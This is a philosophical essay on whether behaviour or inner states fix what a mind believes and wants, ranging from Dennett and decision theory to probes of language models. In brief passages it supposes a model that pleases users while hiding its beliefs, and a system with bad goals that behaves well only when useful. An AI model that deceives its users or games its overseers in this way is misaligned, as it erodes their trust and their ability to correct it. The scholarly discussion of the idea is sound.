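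Dennett holds that to be a believer is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. A woman believes that it is raining if the most predictive interpretation of her includes that belief. On this view even a thermostat has a few simple beliefs, but a lectern has none. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we can predict that it will stay put without attributing any beliefs to it.

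For Dennett, belief is not just in the eye of the beholder, because how well the intentional stance works doesn't depend on us, even though we choose whether to take it and a good enough physicist would never need it. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. He thinks they would still miss something unless they saw that the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) makes a similar point about programs in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He argues that even someone who has a program's complete listing may do better to ascribe beliefs to it, because a simulation could be a billion times too slow.

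### Nine hundred dots

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks when a pattern is really there and not just something an observer reads into the data. His example is a set of six small pictures, or frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A computer printed every row by the same rule, alternating ten black dots with ten white, which produces five black bars. It also added random errors, more in some frames than in others, so the bars are almost perfect in one frame and invisible in another.

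To send someone an exact copy of a frame, you could list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Or you could send the rule together with a list of exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. He is relying on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, on which a series is random if nothing shorter than the series itself will reproduce it. If a fraction *p* of the dots have the wrong colour, the most efficient list of exceptions takes on average about

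900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)] bits.

Listing the exceptions takes 73 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong, 422 if one in ten is wrong, and 730 if a quarter are. If half are wrong, the exceptions alone take the full 900 bits and sending the rule as well makes the message longer, so by Dennett's test that frame no longer contains the bars.

The method of description has to work for every possible frame, because otherwise you could make any frame look simple by giving it a short name. A pattern can be real even if nobody has noticed it. If you converted the dots into a string of letters and digits, you would probably never spot the bars, but the short description would still exist.

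Suppose Jones bets on the colour of the next dot using only the rule of ten black and ten white, and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time. But his calculations take much longer, and he places fewer bets. Both get rich, and Dennett concludes that both patterns are real. Which one to use depends on how much time you have and how much mistakes cost.

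Dennett moves from dots to beliefs using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway invented. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours switched on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly. But one could build a chess computer out of such cells, and it might need ten trillion of them, so predicting its next move from the rule would take a vast calculation. An observer who realised that it was playing chess could look for a good move instead, though he would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly. Dennett thinks that attributing beliefs and desires to people saves us as much effort, with a similar risk of error.

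### Brown, Jones and Ella

Brown and Jones now interpret a woman named Ella. Their interpretations agree in outline. Both might say that she likes to talk about football on Mondays and that she thinks a chess player should bring out the queen early. But each of them simplifies her in his own way, so they attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to her and sometimes make different predictions. To put numbers on Dennett's example, suppose they predict what she will do on 1,000 occasions:

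| | Jones right | Jones wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brown right | 850 | 50 |
| Brown wrong | 50 | 50 |

Brown and Jones are each right 90% of the time. When both are wrong, both attribute the error to noise. When only Brown is right, his interpretation seems better, but Jones is the only one right just as often. There may also be no pattern in which of them is right when they disagree, in which case neither can improve his interpretation by studying the cases where only the other was right.

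In one serious disagreement, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. Dennett denies that her suicide would show Brown's interpretation to be the true one. Jones could count her death as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Over the long run, Jones's interpretation is as reliable as Brown's. Dennett concludes that they have found two real patterns in one person's behaviour, although they disagree about which parts of it are pattern and which are noise, and that no deeper fact settles the disagreement.

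An interpreter cannot excuse every failure in this way. If he insists that Ella did not know the gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for chocolates, and that she mistook them because she was having a fantasy, and so on, his interpretation has failed.

Dennett expects someone to object that a closer look at Ella just before her death would favour Brown. He agrees that it would, but says that both men had chosen to ignore such details, which are visible only from the design or physical stance. This reply is the weakest part of his argument. Ella might write to her sister or find a new home for her dog, and anyone could make sense of those actions from the intentional stance. Jones could dismiss each as noise, but he would soon sound like the man with the chocolates. The argument is more convincing about steak and lobster, because little else in Ella's life bears on which she wanted.

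The compression test doesn't decide between them either. It was meant to establish whether a pattern is there, and two patterns can both pass it. We could add the length of each interpretation to the length of its list of exceptions and choose the smaller total. A smaller total would make Brown's description more economical, but it wouldn't show that Jones's pattern is an illusion.

### Why Dennett rejects the comparison with temperature

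Davidson compared the choice between interpretations to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett thinks the analogy is flawed. Two people who use different scales will never bet against each other on whether a pond will freeze, because each can convert the other's readings. Brown and Jones do bet against each other. They disagree about what Ella will do, so no formula converts one interpretation into the other. Dennett thinks Davidson's philosophy allows him to accept this, but that he would then have to admit that indeterminacy is not trivial.

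The example also differs from Quine's in that his rival dictionaries are supposed to fit everything the speakers would ever say, whereas Brown's and Jones's interpretations each fit Ella imperfectly. Lewis accepted ties between imperfect interpretations, so Dennett's disagreement with him is narrower than it looks. But Dennett thinks no interpretation of anyone will work perfectly.

In a footnote, Dennett describes two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but think it is running different programs. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which of its responses are errors. For example, a device might test the whole numbers from 2 to 10 and light up only for 3, 5 and 7. One engineer could say that it detects odd numbers and makes a mistake at 9, and another that it detects prime numbers and makes a mistake at 2. Dennett thinks the question of which program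 such a machine is really running has no answer.

These engineers make the same predictions, so they have nothing to bet on, but their accounts differ in more than notation because the engineers would repair the device differently. Similarly, two friends might agree that a man will keep dieting during the week and eating cake at weekends, but disagree about whether the dieting or the cake goes against what he really wants, and therefore about how to help him.

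### A long enough cipher has one solution

McCarthy thought that philosophers made rival interpretations seem far more likely than they are. McCarthy (1986) explained why in a letter to Dennett, using an analogy with codebreaking. In a simple substitution cipher, the sender replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to do this, and a three-letter cipher text could mean "dog", "cat" or hundreds of other things. But every further letter rules out most of the remaining keys, because few strings of letters make sense in English. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that about 28 letters are usually enough to leave a single solution:

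letters needed = log₂(number of keys) / redundancy per letter ≈ 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28.

It takes 88.4 bits to pick out one key. A random letter carries 4.7 bits, but a letter of English carries only about 1.5 because the rest of the text makes it partly predictable. The difference is the redundancy. After ten letters, about 10¹⁷ wrong keys should still produce something that makes sense, but after forty, the chance that even one does is about one in a trillion. The exact threshold depends on the assumptions. The textbook *Cryptography* uses a slightly higher redundancy and gets 25, while *Information Theory* (2005), a set of course notes, gets 22 by allowing for letters that a short message does not contain.

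People produce far more behaviour than forty letters. McCarthy thought that finding a chemistry book that also made sense as a novel in another language was about as likely as a philosopher dying because all the air happened to rush away from his nose. He allowed for exceptions where a problem has some symmetry, and he sent Dennett two sentences whose ciphers have a second solution for Dennett to find. One was "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" (the prisoner is dead, he said nothing). The letter *m* occurs only once, so its symbol could also stand for *f*, which makes the prisoner *fort* (strong) instead of dead. The sentence has thirty letters, slightly more than Shannon's figure.

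Dennett had already credited McCarthy with the analogy and called the danger of radically different interpretations of a human being "practically negligible". A simple thermostat's belief could be about the temperature of a room, the water in a tank or the speed of a train, depending on what we connect it to. If we give it eyes, ears, some geography and the job of buying its own fuel, each addition makes it harder to find anything else its belief could be about. In a passage in *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013), he repeats that ties are vanishingly unlikely but maintains that the principle still holds. More facts about behaviour rule out the rivals, and if two interpretations passed every test, nothing further would make one of them right.

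The codebreaker's confidence depends on a limit on the possible keys. If the sender uses a fresh random key as long as the message, every message of that length is a possible solution, however much text the codebreaker collects. In interpretation, the key would be the scheme that connects what a person does with what she believes and wants. An interpreter who may use a different scheme for every action can attribute any beliefs and desires he likes. Charity, humanity and Lewis's principles all limit which schemes he may use. But the codebreaker's limit reflects a fact about the sender, who did use one key from a known set, and it is not obvious that the interpreter's limit reflects any such fact about Ella unless something inside her corresponds to the sender's key.

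Requiring schemes to be short would not rule out every rival either. The woman who wants to get soaked and always chooses badly takes hardly longer to describe than the woman who wants to stay dry and chooses well. The two descriptions are an example of the symmetry that McCarthy treated as an exception.

The analogy also assumes that a solution must fit every letter, whereas Brown and Jones both ignore some of what Ella does. If the codebreaker may dismiss a tenth of the letters as misprints, then by a similar calculation it takes about 39 letters, instead of 28, to rule out completely different solutions. But even a long text can still allow solutions that differ only in a few places, as Brown's and Jones's interpretations do. The reply from cryptography is therefore strong against the idea that nearly all of Ella's beliefs could be indeterminate, but much weaker against indeterminacy about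 one important desire.

In his notes on Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*, McCarthy (1990) makes another objection, which doesn't depend on codes: scientists want more than prediction. Someone could predict the paths of the planets forever without knowing that energy is conserved. If he is right, Brown and Jones could predict Ella equally well even though only one of them understood her.

### Can biology decide?

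In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan argues that natural selection supplies the kind of fact Dennett thinks is missing. Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the marks on it resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the marks to resemble the rest of Stockholm only if you thought someone had drawn a map. Similarly, a creature's few sensible actions give us little reason to expect more of them unless something designed it to act sensibly. Natural selection designed us that way, partly by equipping us to learn. Millikan infers that the intentional stance depends on the design stance, and that a belief is about whatever selection or learning designed it to represent.

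She accepts that this leaves some beliefs imprecise. When a frog snaps at a fly, the signal from its eye may represent a fly, food or protein, and the frog's evolutionary history may not favour any one of these. But she thinks such indeterminacy stays local. On Quine's and Davidson's accounts, an interpreter can change one attribution and compensate by changing many others. Natural selection has no beliefs and makes no inferences, so what it selected one organ to do does not depend in this way on how we interpret other organs. Our evidence about what it selected may be poor, but that does not make the history indeterminate.

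Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, had already denied that function is a firmer foundation than belief. People buy old flat irons to use as bookends, so what a thing is for need not be what its maker intended, and biologists work out what an organ is for by asking what it would be good at. He sees no reason why there must be one right answer. He also recalls signalling that a runner was out while shouting "Safe!" when he was umpiring a baseball game. He could not say which he had meant, and he doubts that looking inside his brain would have to settle it. Millikan can accept such cases, since she allows that a system may have no definite content when it goes wrong.

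Millikan's distinction between poor evidence and indeterminate history seems right. But natural selection explains why people want food better than it explains why Ella wants steak. To explain Ella's desire, Millikan has to appeal to what Ella has learned, and it is not clear that this would favour Brown's interpretation over Jones's.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) agrees with Dennett that some beliefs are indeterminate and that no hidden fact decides when the evidence does not, but he finds Dennett's method too loose. He objects that talk of a "stance" suggests we may see beliefs wherever we like. Bennett would attribute beliefs and desires only where they unify behaviour that no single mechanism explains. This excludes thermostats and an animal that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical. An animal that runs, climbs, swims or digs, depending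 on where the food is, qualifies because what these occasions have in common is that on each of them it can get food. By this standard, the device that lights up for 3, 5 and 7 is too simple to make errors, so we can learn little about people from the engineers' dispute.

Bennett also thinks we can identify an animal's mistakes without knowing how it evolved, since people were attributing beliefs to one another long before Darwin. Suppose an animal snaps up flies and, occasionally, a piece of bark blowing past. It may be mistaking the bark for a fly, or it may just want small dark things. To decide, Dennett would ask why selection favoured the behaviour, while Bennett would look at what else the animal does. If it also catches flies in other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, it wants flies and the bark was a mistake. Bennett does think evolution helps explain why an animal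 that has found food in familiar ways will probably find it in new ones, which is close to Millikan's point. But he says the ability to learn would explain this too.

Looking at the rest of someone's behaviour should break many ties between interpretations, including some between Brown's and Jones's. Bennett admits it may not break all of them. If the fly-catcher never meets flies or bark in any other way, we may have to leave open what it wants. He thinks this matters little as long as we can identify its mistakes elsewhere. That is reasonable for a fly-catcher, but Ella's friends could not be so relaxed about the question that divides Brown and Jones.

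## The view that inner states, not behaviour, settle what someone believes and wants

Realists about belief and desire would advise Ella's friends to stop comparing predictions and ask what is going on in her head. Realists think Brown and Jones are guessing at the same inner states, so where the two disagree, at most one of them is right. The best-known realist, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, held that beliefs and desires are inner representations that cause a person's behaviour.

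Goldstein and Levinstein call this view representationalism in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. It holds that the woman with the umbrella believes that it will rain if she has an inner state that represents rain and plays the role of a belief. For example, dark clouds tend to produce the state, and it combines with her desires to make her act. A desire for rain would have the same content but a different role. Different inner states could therefore lead two women to carry umbrellas on exactly the same days. Their behaviour underdetermines which states they have, but there is still a fact of the matter.

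A realist has to explain what makes an inner state represent one thing rather than another. Fodor argued that a concept refers to zebras if zebras cause it as a matter of law and its other causes depend on that connection. A mule with painted stripes can also make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras do. This lets Fodor call the thought about the mule a mistake without appealing to charity. His account doesn't obviously determine whether the concept refers to zebras or to undetached zebra parts, so Quine's puzzle about reference arises for inner states as well as for words.

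### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block gave realists a famous example in 1981: a machine in which programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with those three lines, and so on. For an hour it talks like an intelligent person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, even a complete account of what a system would say in any hour-long conversation does not settle whether it thinks.

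Interpretationists hold that having beliefs and desires consists in being correctly interpretable as having them. On the version Lederman and Mahowald set out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, the hypothesis that a system has beliefs and desires should make accurate predictions, apply in a wide range of circumstances and be easy to use. They argue that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would have no beliefs even if it fooled someone for an hour, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better.

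This reply works less well for Block's machine, which makes no mistakes during the hour. Its table is also too large for anyone to use to predict what it says. If the judge can choose among a thousand remarks at each of thirty turns, the table needs 10⁹⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Treating the machine as a believer would be by far the easiest way to predict it. An interpretationist could point out that the machine fails in the sixty-first minute, or accept that it has beliefs. She could also argue that we shouldn't draw conclusions from a machine nobody could build. I find this last reply fairly convincing, since any good talker that fits inside the universe has to work out its answers from something much more compact than a table, but that is a fact about what is inside the talker.

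The example gives Fodor only limited support, because someone can deny that the table thinks without accepting that each belief is a separate inner representation. Lederman and Mahowald add that ancient people correctly attributed beliefs to one another despite being wrong about biology, and that aliens with very different insides could plausibly have beliefs too. A realist can accept both points, since people could recognise water long before they knew about hydrogen, and an alien's inner states could play the same roles as ours while being made of something else.

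### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text. Lederman and Mahowald argue that interpretationists have a good case for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to these models. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will probably say, when asked, that Lu holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle explain these answers by the model's training and weights, but it is much easier to suppose that it believes what we told it. Even claims the model makes up can help us predict its other answers. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. If it contradicted itself about everything, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs.

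Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, because interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together and so require behaviour that promotes goals. Coding agents, which are language models that write and test software, seem to behave this way when they make a plan and revise it after a failed test. The agents' goals come from the user's instructions, but this objection seems weak to me, since a soldier may want to carry out his orders. Goldstein and Levinstein worry more about instability, because a small change in the wording of a request can greatly change what a model does.

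They suggest two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a single agent may want to please the user throughout and not always say what it believes. These replies are rival interpretations of the same transcripts, and the model lies only under the second. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists, because researchers can examine everything inside a model.

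### Information and use

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes three sets of facts that an interpreter might start from. Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour, and Lewis's starts from all the physical facts about Karl, the person being interpreted. An interpreter of a computer system can start from computational facts, such as its algorithm, weights, current activity and history. Lewis never expected anyone to know everything about Karl, but engineers can know nearly all the computational facts about a language model.

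Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. The log of a chess program might record that it has the goal of winning, assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and so adopts the goal of making that move. The log has to record propositions rather than just active concepts, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that is representing an instruction not to kill humans. It also has to record the system's attitude to each proposition, since believing that a war has started is very different from wanting one.

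To write such a log, we need to know what makes an inner state mean what it does. Chalmers finds two principles in most theories about this:

- Information: a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those in which the system evolved or trained. Some cells in the visual system represent edges because they fire when edges are present.
- Use: a state represents whatever it leads the system to act on. If strengthening a state makes a system talk about cats or look for them, that is evidence that the state represents cats.

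Chalmers thinks neither the information principle nor the use principle is enough on its own. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy. Use works better for abstract ideas but often leaves several interpretations open. He combines the two, giving information the central role in perception and use the central role in thought.

Combining them seems to help more with beliefs than with desires. If a state in the woman's brain becomes stronger whenever the forecast gets worse, that is good evidence that it represents the chance of rain. But her desire to stay dry need not correlate with being dry, since it may be strongest when she is soaked. An interpreter therefore has to identify the desire mainly by its use, which requires knowing her beliefs first.

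### What researchers have found inside language models

Causal tracing is one way to look for a belief inside a language model. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and it answered "Paris". They scrambled its internal activity for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activity one piece at a time. Restoring certain activity in the middle layers was especially effective at bringing "Paris" back. When researchers altered that part of the model so that it answered "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

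Chalmers notes that this apparent change of belief is fragile. The altered model does not answer "the Eiffel Tower" when given "Rome has a tower called". The method also tests only one fact at a time, and researchers have used it to study belief or knowledge, not goals.

Another method uses a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from a model's internal activity. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules. Their probes identified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When they changed the internal activity to represent a different board, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. This is strong evidence that the model keeps track of the game and uses that information. But the researchers could train their probes only because they knew what was on each square.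 Nobody has a list of correct answers for a system's desires, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to them.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to find its way through simple mazes. A model that takes a wrong turn might not be pursuing the goal, or it might be wrong about where things are. The researchers used a probe to reconstruct the model's own map of each maze. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were the best moves on that map.

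This suggests that many of the errors came from false beliefs, not from a missing goal. But some of the agreement must be chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed map (about 87% against 82.5%), which is odd if the map shows what the model believed. Arghal and colleagues suspect that their method made the model's vague sense of position look too precise. Preliminary attempts to change the model's behaviour by altering a single layer failed.

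In another test, the maze contained a useless key. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The model may have wanted the key or wrongly thought it would need one, and a map of where things are would look the same in either case.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found a more direct sign of goals in a model that writes computer code. They gave it a list of steps, such as checking whether any words in a list are palindromes. They could usually tell from a small set of the model's components which step it would carry out next, several words or symbols before it began. When they copied the activity of these components into the model as it worked on a program in a different language, it carried out the same step in that language up to 96% of the time. When they made the components read a different list of instructions,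 the model switched to that list's next step about 94% of the time.

Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that these states count as goals by Fodor's standard, because the model can satisfy them or fail to, and their content is explicitly represented when they cause behaviour. They would not count if a goal had to be a single state that lasts until the task is done, since the model seems to work out the goal repeatedly by rereading its instructions. It is also unclear whether they are desires. The user had listed the steps, so a state meaning "check for palindromes next" might be a belief about what the user asked for, which affects the model's behaviour only because the model also wants to comply. Copying the state would change the model's behaviour whether it was a belief or a desire.

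### Does looking inside need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that interpretability methods are too fragile to identify beliefs, desires or intentions by themselves. A probe that seems to detect what a model considers true might instead be detecting what experts widely believe. One probe for truth failed on sentences containing "not", although later probes have done better.

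Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Both states can guide what she says and fit with her other assumptions, so researchers using a probe could easily mistake one for the other. Philosophers distinguish the two by varying the situation. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, whereas the lawyer may drop her assumption when she decides whether to lend the client money. Friedman and Duede would therefore study how a model behaves as researchers vary its instructions, its tools and the conversation so far.

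They compare this to research on fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Scientists had tested these fish with signals that covered the whole body. They then watched the fish hunt and learned that prey produce much more localised signals. When they tested the fish with localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

This is a good criticism of studies that examine a model in only one kind of task, but it is less of a problem for Fodor. He could agree that we need behaviour to find out which inner state is a belief, just as a doctor needs symptoms to find a disease. Researchers can also use probes while they vary the situation. Arghal and colleagues point out that behaviour has limits as evidence, since a system with bad goals might behave well whenever that was useful to it. Friedman and Duede don't reject looking inside, but they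 think behaviour should guide the search.

### Reading values from a complete model of a brain

June Ku (2019), in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, proposes a way to read a person's values from the person's brain. Ku assumes a complete causal model of the brain and unlimited computing power, so the proposal defines what a machine should look for and is not a practical method. The machine searches for a decision algorithm that matches how the brain works. This algorithm describes the person in terms of probabilities, preferences and choices.

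Let *T* take each brain state to the next one, let *D* do the same for states of the decision algorithm, and let *f* translate brain states into states of the algorithm. Leaving out inputs from the senses, the match requires that

*f*(*T*(*b*)) = *D*(*f*(*b*))

for every brain state *b*. In other words, letting the brain run and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. Many algorithms might pass this test. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the machine should choose the one that best satisfies several further criteria. It should greatly compress the description of how the brain works, have coherent probabilities, choose effective means to its ends, and explain as much as possible. Ku's earlier summary also includes charity. Like Dennett, Ku values short descriptions, but here they have to fit the brain's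 causal structure as well as what the person does.

Matching the brain's structure would settle some questions that behaviour leaves open, such as why the woman takes the herbal pill. If a brain state that formed when she read about the pill's benefits helps cause her to take it each morning, she probably takes it to prevent colds. If that state plays no part, she more likely just enjoys the ritual.

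But Block's table could meet the requirement of a match. Suppose the programmers filled it by recording what one intelligent person would say. We could translate each place in the table into the state of mind that person would be in at that point in the conversation, and the equation would hold throughout. Compression would even favour this translation, because describing a person takes far less space than describing the table. To exclude it, Ku would need to require that different beliefs and desires correspond to different parts of the machine.

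The match also doesn't rule out the perverse account of the woman with the umbrella, since an algorithm with every value reversed can match her brain just as well. Ku can reject that algorithm only because it chooses poor means to its ends. Similarly, if a scan revealed a step that doubles some signal before she decides, one interpreter could treat the doubling as part of how much she wants to stay dry and another could treat it as a bias in her reasoning.

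The result also depends on how much weight each criterion gets. Suppose one algorithm scores 90 for compression and 80 for rationality, and another scores 85 and 95. The second wins if the two criteria count equally, but the first wins if compression counts more than three times as much. If the algorithms attribute different desires to the woman, two machines that use these two weightings will try to give her different things, even though both have complete knowledge of her brain.

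## Whether a person's choices fix their beliefs and desires

Ku's method needs a complete model of someone's brain, but many philosophers and economists have hoped to work out what a person believes and wants from her choices alone. A single choice isn't enough, since every combination of belief and desire along a curve explained why the woman carried her umbrella. But suppose we knew which option she would choose from every pair. A representation theorem shows that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, we can describe her as maximising expected utility. Some of these theorems also show that only one set of probabilities can be used in that description, which suggests that a complete record of her choices would reveal her beliefs.

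### Ramsey's bets

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the first such method in 1926. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a woman would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than to Bangkok, and to Bangkok than to Amsterdam. Her ranking doesn't show how strong these preferences are, or anything about her beliefs.

As *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains, Ramsey begins by looking for an ethically neutral proposition, meaning one whose truth makes no difference to her in itself, and which she thinks is as likely to be true as not. A coin landing heads might qualify. We offer her Cardiff if the coin lands heads and Amsterdam if it lands tails, or the same bet with the cities swapped. If *b* is her degree of belief in heads, and she doesn't mind which bet she gets, then

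*b* × Cardiff + (1 − *b*) × Amsterdam = *b* × Amsterdam + (1 − *b*) × Cardiff.

Since she values the two cities differently, *b* must be 0.5.

The coin now gives us a scale. Let Amsterdam be worth 0 and Cardiff 1. Anything she likes exactly as much as a coin toss between them is worth 0.5, and anything she likes as much as a coin toss between *that* and Cardiff is worth 0.75. Suppose Bangkok turns out to be worth 0.75. Finally, we use the scale to measure her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a bet that gives her Cardiff if it rains tomorrow and Amsterdam if it doesn't, her degree of belief in rain is 0.75. (This assumes that tomorrow's rain doesn't affect how much she would enjoy the holidays.)

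### Why Davidson preferred Jeffrey's theory

Davidson thought a radical interpreter could not use Ramsey's method, because she would have to describe the bets to a person in a language that person understands. He turned instead to Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory, in which people have preferences about which propositions are true and nobody has to offer them bets. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that some bets are impossible anyway. For example, nobody could really offer a woman sunshine tomorrow if a coin lands heads, because no coin toss could determine the weather.

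Jeffrey defines the value of a proposition as the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each of them is if the proposition is true:

value of *X* = sum of (probability of *X*ᵢ given *X*) × (value of *X*ᵢ).

Broome gives the example of a swim with friends. If a swimmer thinks she has a 0.1 chance of cramp, and the swim is worth −20 to her with cramp and 10 without, then the swim is worth 0.1 × −20 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. The value of −20 is itself an average, since a swimmer with cramp might or might not drown, and these possibilities can be divided further without end, so no outcome has a value independent of her beliefs.

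The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory, and both Davidson and Lewis relied on it. Davidson's interpreter applies it to sentences, by observing which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true. The interpreter doesn't yet know what any of the sentences mean, but to use the theorem he has to know which are negations or combinations of others. Davidson therefore proposed to find the logical connectives first, starting with the Sheffer stroke (|), which means "not both", because all the others can be defined from it. "Not *X*" is *X* | *X*, and "*X* and *Y*" is (*X* | *Y*) | (*X* | *Y*).

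Preferences give some clues to which expression is the stroke. On Jeffrey's theory, the value of "It will rain or it won't" is an average of the values of its two halves, so nobody can prefer both a sentence and its negation to a tautology. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson wonder how the interpreter could tell whether a speaker picks a sentence because she wants it to be true or because she thinks it is. They also cite Wlodek Rabinowicz's objection that Bolker's theorem needs more propositions than any language has sentences.

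### Two accounts of one set of preferences

Even if Davidson's interpreter could discover all of a speaker's preferences, more than one set of beliefs would fit them. Suppose a woman's firm will either promote her, leave her where she is or dismiss her. Call the probability of any proposition *P* and its value *V*, and set the scale so that a proposition that is bound to be true has a value of 0. As Broome explains, we can then replace her probabilities and values with

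*P*′ = *P*(1 + *cV*)

*V*′ = *V* / (1 + *cV*)

for any number *c* that keeps 1 + *cV* positive. With *c* = 0.25, the results are as follows.

| | *P* | *V* | *P*′ | *V*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.3 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.33 |
| No change | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Dismissal | 0.3 | −2 | 0.15 | −4 |
| Promotion or no change | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Promotion or dismissal | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
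| No change or dismissal | 0.7 | −0.86 | 0.55 | −1.09 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two columns of values rank the seven propositions in the same order, with the same ties. On the first interpretation, she thinks promotion and dismissal are equally likely, and she wants promotion as much as she fears dismissal. On the second, she thinks promotion is three times as likely as dismissal, but she dreads dismissal far more than she wants promotion. The interpretations also differ on whether she thinks promotion is more likely than no change.

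The method works because it does not change the product of probability and value (0.45 × 1.33 is 0.6, and so is 0.3 × 2), and because *V*′ always rises when *V* rises. Dividing the three cases more finely would make no difference, and neither would giving her new evidence. Once she learns that the firm has lost a big contract, the value she gives to promotion is the value she used to give to promotion *and* a lost contract, and that combination already had the same place in her ranking under both interpretations.

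A bet would not settle the matter. Suppose that on the first interpretation a small prize is worth the same to her whatever happens at work. She will then prefer a ticket that pays if nothing changes to one that pays if she gets her promotion, because she gives the first outcome a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.3. The second interpretation predicts the same preference, because on it the prize is worth less than half as much to her after a promotion as it is if nothing changes, and receiving a ticket slightly alters how likely she thinks each outcome is.

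Her preferences do rule out many interpretations. Because 1 + *cV* has to stay positive, *c* must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so the probability she gives to promotion is below 0.6. The probability of no change is 0.4 on every interpretation, since the value of no change is 0. If her values had neither an upper nor a lower limit, *c* would have to be 0 and her preferences would fix all her probabilities.

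Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are unlimited in this way, and it would be odd if only someone with unlimited desires could have definite beliefs. They add that unlimited values lead to paradoxes such as the St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with every coin toss until the coin lands heads, making the game worth more than any finite sum. Broome replies that this game assigns prizes to arbitrary chances, which Jeffrey's theory doesn't allow. But he also points out that someone who can always imagine something better may still have limited values. They could value a series of prospects at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, each better than the last, and never reach 1.

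### A trilemma for interpreters

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing representation theorem fails the radical interpreter in at least one of three ways: it leaves open what a person believes, requires her preferences to meet conditions that real people cannot satisfy, or requires information the interpreter cannot have.

Jeffrey's theory does not fix a person's beliefs uniquely, and this undermines the next stage of Davidson's method, in which the interpreter applies charity to the sentences a speaker holds true. Suppose the woman holds a sentence true if she gives it a probability of at least 0.8. She then holds "I will keep my job" true on the second interpretation, where its probability is 0.85, but not on the first, where it is 0.7. An interpreter who wants to make her beliefs true will start from different sentences depending on which interpretation he accepts.

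Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, explain why the difference always affects which propositions she thinks more likely. Jeffrey's theory covers infinitely many propositions, and two probability functions that rank them all in the same order must be identical.

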